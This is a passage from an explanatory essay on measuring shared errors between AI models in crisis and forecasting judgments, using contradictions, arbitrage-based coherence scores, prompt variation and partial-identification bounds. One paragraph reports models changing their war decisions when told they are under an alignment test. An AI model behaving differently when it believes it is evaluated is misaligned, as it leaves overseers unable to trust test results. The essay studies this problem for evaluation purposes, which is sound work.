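The same approach works for intentions if the wording allows for an undecided leader, as "the leader has decided to attack" and "the leader has not decided to attack" do. If the claims were "plans to attack" and "plans to keep the peace", two models that rejected both could be right if the leader were undecided.

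Vague words can also make both claims true. In January 2026, American special forces seized Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. Quartz reported that the prediction market Polymarket refused to count the raid as an invasion, because its contract required an offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela". The claims "the United States will use military force in Venezuela in January" and "the United States will not invade Venezuela in January" look like opposites, but on Polymarket's reading both came true. If two models had accepted both claims, they would have been right both times, but a test that treated the claims as contradictory would have wrongly recorded a shared error.

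Mismatched dates cause the same problem. If State A uses force only on 20 April, "State A will use force by 1 June" and "State A will not use force in May" are both true.

A pair in which both claims are true can push the floor above the actual rate of shared error, so that it is no longer a lower bound. If reviewers can't rule out that two of the 100 pairs are like this, they should subtract two from the count, which lowers a floor of 6% to 4%.

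### From contradictions to guaranteed profits

Many crisis judgments are probabilities. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that State A will fire in May and, in another session, a 55% chance that it won't. Neither forecast would be refuted by what State A does, but they can't both be right because they add up to 115% instead of 100%. If these were prices, a trader could sell one ticket that pays $1 if State A fires and another that pays $1 if it doesn't, collecting $1.15 and paying out $1 whatever happened.

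Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use the size of such a guaranteed profit, or arbitrage, to measure inconsistency. In their version, a trader who moves a forecast from p to s earns log(s/p) if the event happens and log((1 − s)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. Let p be the forecast for a claim and n the forecast for its negation. A trader who moves them to s and 1 − s, so that they add up to 100%, earns

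- 2 log s − log(p(1 − n)) if the claim is true
- 2 log(1 − s) − log((1 − p)n) if it is false

Raising s increases the first amount and reduces the second, so the guaranteed profit is highest where the two are equal. Solving for s gives a profit of

−2 log(√(p(1 − n)) + √((1 − p)n))

The measure is zero when p and n add up to 1. For 60% and 55% it is about 0.023, above the researchers' cut-off of 0.01 for a failed check. The same inconsistency scores higher when forecasts are near certainty. Forecasts of 50% and 60% and forecasts of 89% and 1% both miss a total of 100% by 10 points, but the first pair scores 0.010 and the second 0.057.

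The same idea covers nine other checks, including one on conditional forecasts. If a model gives a 50% chance of mobilisation, and a 40% chance of an attack if there is mobilisation, it should give a 20% chance that both will happen.

Paleka and colleagues then compared consistency with accuracy, using questions that resolved between May and August 2024 and models of that period, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Forecasters whose answers allowed more arbitrage tended to have worse Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.62 on questions from forecasting platforms and 0.49 on questions written from news articles. The conditional check had the strongest correlations with Brier score, at 0.92 and 0.71. The simple negation check was unreliable, at 0.60 on one set and −0.36 on the other. The study covered only a few forecasters, and part of the correlation may exist because better models are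 both more consistent and more accurate.

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) also found a link between coherence and accuracy. They asked 15 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, about 14 related events concerning a stock's return the next day, each in a separate session. To measure coherence, they calculated the largest profit a trader could guarantee by betting against a model's full set of answers. The models' coherence and accuracy rankings had a correlation of 0.91, though some models may have learned the actual returns in training.

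Recent models pass the easiest checks. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reported that most models handled mutually exclusive and nested questions correctly, and called this ability largely mature. But contradictions still occur. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), one model, Qwen3.8-27B, gave a claim and its negation probabilities on the same side of 50% in 57 pairs.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, used a harder test that resembles intelligence work. In one item, several sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and the model has to judge from a newspaper's record whether it is careful or careless. The correct chance that it is careful is about 26%. The chance of closure is 11% if it is careful and 37% if it isn't, so the overall chance should be

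0.26 × 0.11 + 0.74 × 0.37 ≈ 0.30

Potash asked seven models for each of these probabilities separately. On average, the direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were within about two percentage points of the figures implied by their other answers. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 had larger gaps, which persisted when Potash reworded the questions. In every model, larger gaps went with larger errors (rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). This is partly inevitable, because when a direct answer differs from the implied figure, at least one of them must be wrong. Haiku's direct answers tended to be higher than its other answers implied and Gemini's tended to be lower, so the gaps did not suggest a common cause.

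Two models can both be incoherent without sharing an error. Suppose one gives 60% to an attack and 55% to no attack, while another gives 30% and 85%. Both totals are 115% instead of 100%. If the best forecast of an attack is 30%, the first model overestimates only the chance of an attack, and the second overestimates only the chance of no attack.

One way to prove that two models share an overestimate is to add up the lower of their forecasts for each claim. If one model gives 70% and 50% and the other gives 60% and 65%, the lower forecasts are 60% and 50%, which add up to 110%. The correct probabilities must add up to 100%, so there is at least one claim that both models overestimate by at least 5 points.

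### Changing a detail that should not matter

Other consistency tests repeat a question or change an irrelevant detail. If the question has only one right answer and the model's answer changes, the model was wrong at least once.

In the nuclear decision benchmark, Jensen and colleagues gave each of eight models every prompt five times. On questions about how far to escalate, a model's five answers all agreed on only 43% of prompts, and the rate ranged from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of the escalation prompts, a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. When a model's answers split three to two, at least two are wrong if one option is best, but there may be no error if two options are equally good.

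A consistent model isn't necessarily cautious. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers. DeepSeek often chose nuclear options, but 78% of those answers were to prompts where it chose a non-nuclear option in another run.

The researchers shuffled the options each time, so the order of the options might explain some of the variation. It probably explains little on escalation, where models chose each of the five positions about 17% to 23% of the time. The largest imbalance was on arms control, where Llama chose the second of two options 65% of the time.

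*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) is an early study of advice that models gave in their own words. Five models of that time advised the American president in a simulated crisis over Taiwan. The researchers scored how much pairs of answers differed in meaning, from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. In a separate check, replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08 and changing the meaning gave 0.37, so they treated 0.25 or more as a real difference. All five models scored above 0.25 when they answered the same prompt repeatedly. The four OpenAI models also gave noticeably different answers to paraphrased prompts, even with random sampling turned off.

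However, different advice isn't always contradictory. In one pair of GPT-4 answers, the first recommended talks through the United Nations and withdrawing a damaged destroyer. The second recommended a closed session of the Security Council, a hotline, and $200 million for automated defences. A president could do nearly all of this at once, so the score shows that the advice was unstable but not how much of it was wrong.

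Irrelevant remarks can also make forecasts less coherent. Andrews and Sarkar added short notes to their stock questions for one model, GPT-OSS-120B. Arbitrage rose significantly after "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and after a remark that the user's phone battery was at 70%. An analyst's small talk could affect a crisis forecast in the same way.

A sign that the model is being tested can also change its answers. Chupilkin added a sentence about a test of alignment with human values, which made all 20 models less willing to start a war and changed what they gave most weight to. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 models' answers without the sentence, while civilian casualties had the largest effect on 12 models' answers with it. This shift happened mainly because success and public support counted for less, and the weight of civilian casualties did not clearly increase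 overall.

Two models that change their answers in the same direction may share an error. Suppose an irrelevant extra sentence lowers one model's score from 25 to 10 and another's from 22 to 8. If the right score is below 22, both models were too willing to fight without the sentence. If it is above 10, both were too reluctant with it. Every possible score meets at least one of these conditions, so the models share an error in at least one version.

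That argument depends on the right score being the same in both versions. The extra sentence may change the question by specifying whose values the model should apply. Even if it does, Chupilkin's result is a warning for every method that uses test questions, because a model that recognises a test may make different mistakes than it does in use.

### When a change of country should change the answer

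The same objection is stronger when researchers change the country. Jensen and colleagues put nine nuclear-armed states into otherwise identical crises. On average, the eight models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, 20% when advising Pakistan and 10% when advising the United States. Seven of the eight chose these options most often for North Korea.

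This could be a shared prejudice, but a country's name also provides relevant information. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. In a sample of the models' explanations, a quarter of those written for China mentioned its no-first-use nuclear policy. Jensen and colleagues therefore decline to call the differences bias. Shrivastava and colleagues also concede that advice might reasonably depend on the countries involved.

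A fair test would remove this information or state it openly. Shrivastava and colleagues replaced country names with colours, which made little difference to how much most models' answers varied. Researchers could also describe each state's forces, allies and nuclear policy in full, then swap two invented names. Any resulting change in a model's advice would be unjustified. With real names, even an exhaustive description may omit relevant facts that were in the models' training data.

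Adding pressure to a prompt raises a similar difficulty. When the researchers added to the nuclear benchmark that the state's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible, DeepSeek chose nuclear options 8.3 percentage points more often, GPT 4.2 points and GLM 4.1 points. The other five models showed no significant change. A threat to a state's survival is a good reason to reconsider a decision, so the increase alone doesn't show that any of the three models made a mistake.

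### Coherent mistakes

A model can pass every consistency test and still be completely wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%. These forecasts are absurd but consistent with one another. A model that answers 50% to every question also passes several of Paleka and colleagues' checks, including negation and paraphrase.

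Suppose two models both mistake a bluff for a planned attack. Each gives a 90% chance of an attack and a 10% chance of no attack, and neither changes its answer when researchers reword the question, reorder the options or hide the country's name. Their consistency floor is zero, as it would be for two models that answered consistently and never made the same mistake.

Making models more consistent could hide shared errors without removing them. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to remove contradictions. It did better on the checks used for the adjustment, but its forecasts did not reliably become more accurate. Andrews and Sarkar eliminated nearly all of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence just by asking about all 14 events in one prompt. If developers train models to avoid contradictions, the floor may fall to zero while the models continue to misread the same bluffs,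 so a low floor is not evidence that two models' errors are independent.

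## Combining the methods in one study

None of these methods alone gives a joint error rate for crisis judgments that never resolve, but several together can narrow the range of possible values. The study below is invented, as are all its figures except those attributed to a named source.

Two models from different developers answer 400 yes/no questions about crises. Each question concerns a hidden fact, such as whether a leader has decided to attack as of a given date, so it has a true answer even if no outsider learns it. Archives have since revealed the answers to 100 of the questions. On these, as in the opening example, model A is wrong on 25%, model B on 30% and both on 20%, so phi is 0.63. On the 300 unresolved questions, the models agree 88% of the time.

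### What the answers alone allow

The models give opposite answers to 36 of the 300 unresolved questions, so they can't both be wrong on those. They give the same answer to the other 264 and could be wrong on any number of them. Without further assumptions, the joint error rate could be anywhere from 0 to 88%.

Economists call a quantity partially identified when the data and stated assumptions rule out some values but leave more than one. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, explains the idea with missing data. When nothing is known about the missing outcomes, counting them all as "no" gives the lowest possible rate, and counting them all as "yes" gives the highest. For joint errors over all 400 questions, these limits are 20/400 (5%) and 320/400 (80%). The 36 disagreements reduce the upper limit to 71%.

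Increasing the sample to 4,000 questions of the same kind would not narrow this range if three-quarters of them were still unresolved. Manski distinguishes this identification problem from sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows.

The 20% joint error rate on the resolved questions may not hold for the unresolved ones, because the questions that archives have settled may be the ones on which the adversary had least to hide. Researchers often assume that missing outcomes resemble the observed ones, but Manski considers this assumption rarely credible when they had no control over which data went missing.

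### Adding contradictions

The researchers now ask each unresolved question again in a separate session, with the claim negated. Suppose the models agree on 88% of these versions too, and on 24 of the 300 questions both models say yes to both versions or both say no to both. On those 24 questions, as with the paired claims in the previous section, both models must be wrong about the same version and right about the other.

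Each model has now given 600 answers. At least 24 of them, or 4%, are shared errors, and at least another 4% are shared correct answers. The joint error rate is therefore between 4% and 84%. (From here on, rates for the unresolved questions cover both versions.)

If all 24 contradictions came from answering yes to both claims in a pair, *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* would put the floor at 8%, because it divides by the number of false claims, one per pair. The agreement rate covers both true and false claims, so a floor combined with it must cover both too.

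### Borrowing error rates from the resolved questions

To narrow the range further, the researchers need to assume something about how often each model is wrong on the unresolved questions. These questions may well be harder than the resolved ones, so instead of using the simplest transfer assumption, that error rates stay the same, the researchers could assume that each model's error rate is between one and two times its rate on the resolved questions. The range would then be 25% to 50% for A and 30% to 60% for B.

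The agreement identity, q = (a − 1 + p₁ + p₂)/2, then gives

- lowest joint error rate: (0.88 − 1 + 0.25 + 0.30)/2 = 0.215
- highest joint error rate: (0.88 − 1 + 0.50 + 0.60)/2 = 0.49

Phi is about 0.71 at the lower end and 0.78 at the upper end, and does not exceed 0.79 for any combination of error rates in between. It varies much less than q because higher error rates also increase the overlap that unrelated mistakes would produce, from 7.5% to 30%.

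*Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) calls assumptions of this kind bounded variation. One of its examples is research on whether capital punishment affects murder rates. A researcher might assume that a state's murder rate would have stayed the same if its law had not changed. Bounded variation replaces this with the weaker claim that the rate would have moved by no more than a stated amount. The weaker claim is easier to believe but leaves a wider range of possible effects, a trade-off Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility.

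Researchers can also use the models' answers to show that such an assumption is false. If two models disagree on 12% of questions, their error rates on those questions can't differ by more than 12 percentage points. Suppose A had been wrong on 10% of the resolved questions and B on 40%. The assumption would then put A's error rate on the unresolved questions at no more than 20% and B's at no less than 40%. Those rates would differ by at least 20 points, so the researchers would have to give up the assumption.

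An assumption that almost contradicts the data is more deceptive than one that does. If the resolved error rates had been 15% and 41%, the assumption would only just fit the 12% disagreement, and the joint error rate would come out between 29% and 30%. The range would be narrow only because of this poor fit, but it would look like a precise finding. *A Simple, Short, but Never-Empty Confidence Interval for Partially Identified Parameters* (2020) warns that a misleadingly narrow result is arguably worse than an empty one.

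### Which conclusions survive a weaker assumption

The models might also make fewer errors on the unresolved questions than on the resolved ones. The table multiplies both error rates by the same factor and keeps agreement at 88%.

| Error rates relative to the resolved questions | A's error rate | B's error rate | Joint error rate | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 12.5% | 15% | 7.8% | 0.50 |
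| Three-quarters | 18.8% | 22.5% | 14.6% | 0.64 |
| The same | 25% | 30% | 21.5% | 0.71 |
| One and a half times | 37.5% | 45% | 35.3% | 0.76 |
| Double | 50% | 60% | 49% | 0.78 |

*Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (2017) instead starts with a conclusion and looks for the weakest assumptions that would support it, given the data. Suppose the conclusion is that both models are wrong on at least 20% of the unresolved questions. By the identity, their error rates on those questions must then add up to at least 52%. The total is 55% on the resolved questions, so the conclusion fails if the total is more than 3 percentage points lower on the unresolved ones. A joint error rate of at least 10% requires a total of only 32%, so that conclusion holds unless the total is more than 40% lower than on the resolved questions.

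The safest conclusion is that the two models' errors are positively correlated. This holds if at least one model is wrong on more than 12% but less than 88% of the questions. If that model's errors were independent of the other's, the two could not agree 88% of the time, whatever the other model's error rate.

### How sampling error widens the limits

The calculations so far treat the error rates of 25% and 30% as exact, but they are estimates from only 100 questions. The joint error rate depends on their sum, which is 55% in the sample, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 39% to 71%. Using this interval in the identity widens the range for the joint error rate from 21.5–49% to about 14–65%. The agreement rate needs no confidence interval if the conclusion is only about these 300 questions, because the researchers have every answer to them.

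Chen and colleagues made a similar allowance when they used three models' labels to estimate how many of 1,000 chatbot responses were toxic. With the models' measured accuracy rates taken at face value, the share was between 50% and 71%. Replacing those rates with cautious lower limits widened the range to 47–74%. (The experts' figure was 65%.)

The interval for the invented study relies on a normal approximation, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against for fewer than a few hundred questions. A bigger problem is that several questions may concern the same crisis. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that allowing for related questions can more than triple the standard error. Suppose the 100 resolved questions cover 20 crises, with five questions on each, and the models' results are the same on all five. The 100 questions then contain only as much information as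 20, and the range becomes roughly 4–84%, which is no better than the researchers had from contradictions alone.

### Fifty recommendations

The same two models also choose among four responses in each of 50 crises, and they pick the same one in 41. Treating this 82% agreement as an upper limit on joint error assumes that each crisis has one best response. No recommendation has resolved, so the error rate needed to continue as before is also missing. The agreement identity fails with four options too, because two wrong answers can differ.

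The best response depends partly on values, and even an agreed goal may not settle the matter if the government doesn't know what the adversary intends. Suppose everyone accepts these scores for two of the responses:

| Response | Score if the adversary is bluffing | Score if the adversary plans to attack | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand firm | 100 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Give way | 40 | 40 | 40 | 60 |

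*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes two rules for such cases. Maximin selects the response whose worst score is highest, which is to give way. Minimax regret compares each response with the best one in each case and selects the response whose largest shortfall is smallest, which is to stand firm. Decision theory does not rank either rule above the other, so a researcher who prefers minimax regret can't call it a shared error when both models recommend giving way.

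The researchers can still report how often the models agree, and how often both depart from a goal or limit the government has stated. If the government has ruled out strikes on foreign soil and both models recommend such a strike in 3 of the 50 crises, the rate of shared departures is 6%, which anyone can check by reading the answers.

They can also compare the models with a panel of specialists. Suppose that in 9 of the 50 crises, both models choose a response that fewer than a tenth of the specialists chose. The models then jointly depart from the panel in 18% of crises. This is not a joint error rate, because the panel is an imperfect reference. Obradović (2022), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, calls a medical test's score against such a reference its "apparent" performance.

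### What to fix in advance

Several choices in this study could change the result, so the researchers should make them before seeing the models' answers. One is the factor of one to two in the assumption about error rates, which someone who wanted an alarming figure could otherwise raise afterwards.

The researchers should write out each claim and its negation, and have reviewers confirm that exactly one of the two must be true. They should also set an end date for the evidence file and check that the models' training data doesn't contain the answers. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) avoided leaked answers by studying a conflict that began after its models' training. If leaks in the invented study had lowered the measured error rates on resolved questions from 35% and 40% to 25% and 30%, the lower limit would be 21.5% instead of the correct 31.5%.

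They should also commit to the truth standard of error. The calculations above don't work for the evidence standard, because two models that disagree can both meet it.

A baseline is the rate of shared error that the researchers compare their result with. A joint error rate of 21.5% is nearly three times the 7.5% expected from unrelated mistakes, but barely above the 20% on resolved questions. The baseline should come from questions of the same format. On the four-option HELM questions, Kim and colleagues found that models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer on about 24% of the questions that at least one of them missed. The invented pair's figure is 57% on the resolved questions, but comparing it with the 24% would exaggerate how unusual the pair is, because two wrong answers to a yes/no question always match.

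The researchers also need a rule for counting refusals. In *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a benchmark of military questions, no model refused more than 1.7% of the questions, but refusals tended to concentrate on high-consequence ones, such as when troops may open fire. Suppose model A refuses 15 of the 300 unresolved questions and the two models agree on 264 of the other 285. The agreement rate is 93% if the researchers drop the refusals and 88% if they count them as disagreements. Reporting both rates, along with the number of questions that both models refuse, lets readers see how often neither government would get an answer.

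Finally, the researchers should record which model gave each answer. When Chen and colleagues used only the number of models that voted "toxic", their range became almost twice as wide.

| Design | Strongest claim it permits | Key assumption | Finding that would refute the claim or its assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on unresolved questions | Joint error is between 0 and 88% | Each question has one right answer | Some questions have no right answer, for example because the options leave out an undecided leader |
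| Agreement plus contradictions | Joint error is between 4% and 84% | Exactly one version of each claim is true | Enough pairs in which both versions are true, or neither is |
| Resolved questions alone | An error correlation on those questions, such as the 0.77 that Spiro measured | The answer key is right and the models had not seen it | Leaked or mistaken answers that account for the overlap |
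| Resolved questions plus agreement on unresolved ones | Joint error is between 21.5% and 49%, before sampling error | Error rates on unresolved questions are one to two times those on resolved ones | Disagreement too rare for any such error rates, or newly opened archives that show rates outside the range |
| Expert panel on factual questions | The true joint error rate is within 10 points of the measured one | The panel is wrong on at most 10% of the questions | A higher panel error rate once the questions resolve |
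| Simulated crises | The models share a particular mistake, such as misreading bluffs, in those simulations | The recorded plans are accurate and the public record gives enough evidence to infer them | The mistake disappears when researchers correct the records or supply the missing evidence |
| Recommendations | The models agree on 82% and both break a stated limit on 6% | Reviewers can tell whether a response breaks the limit | Reviewers reading the same answers reach different verdicts |
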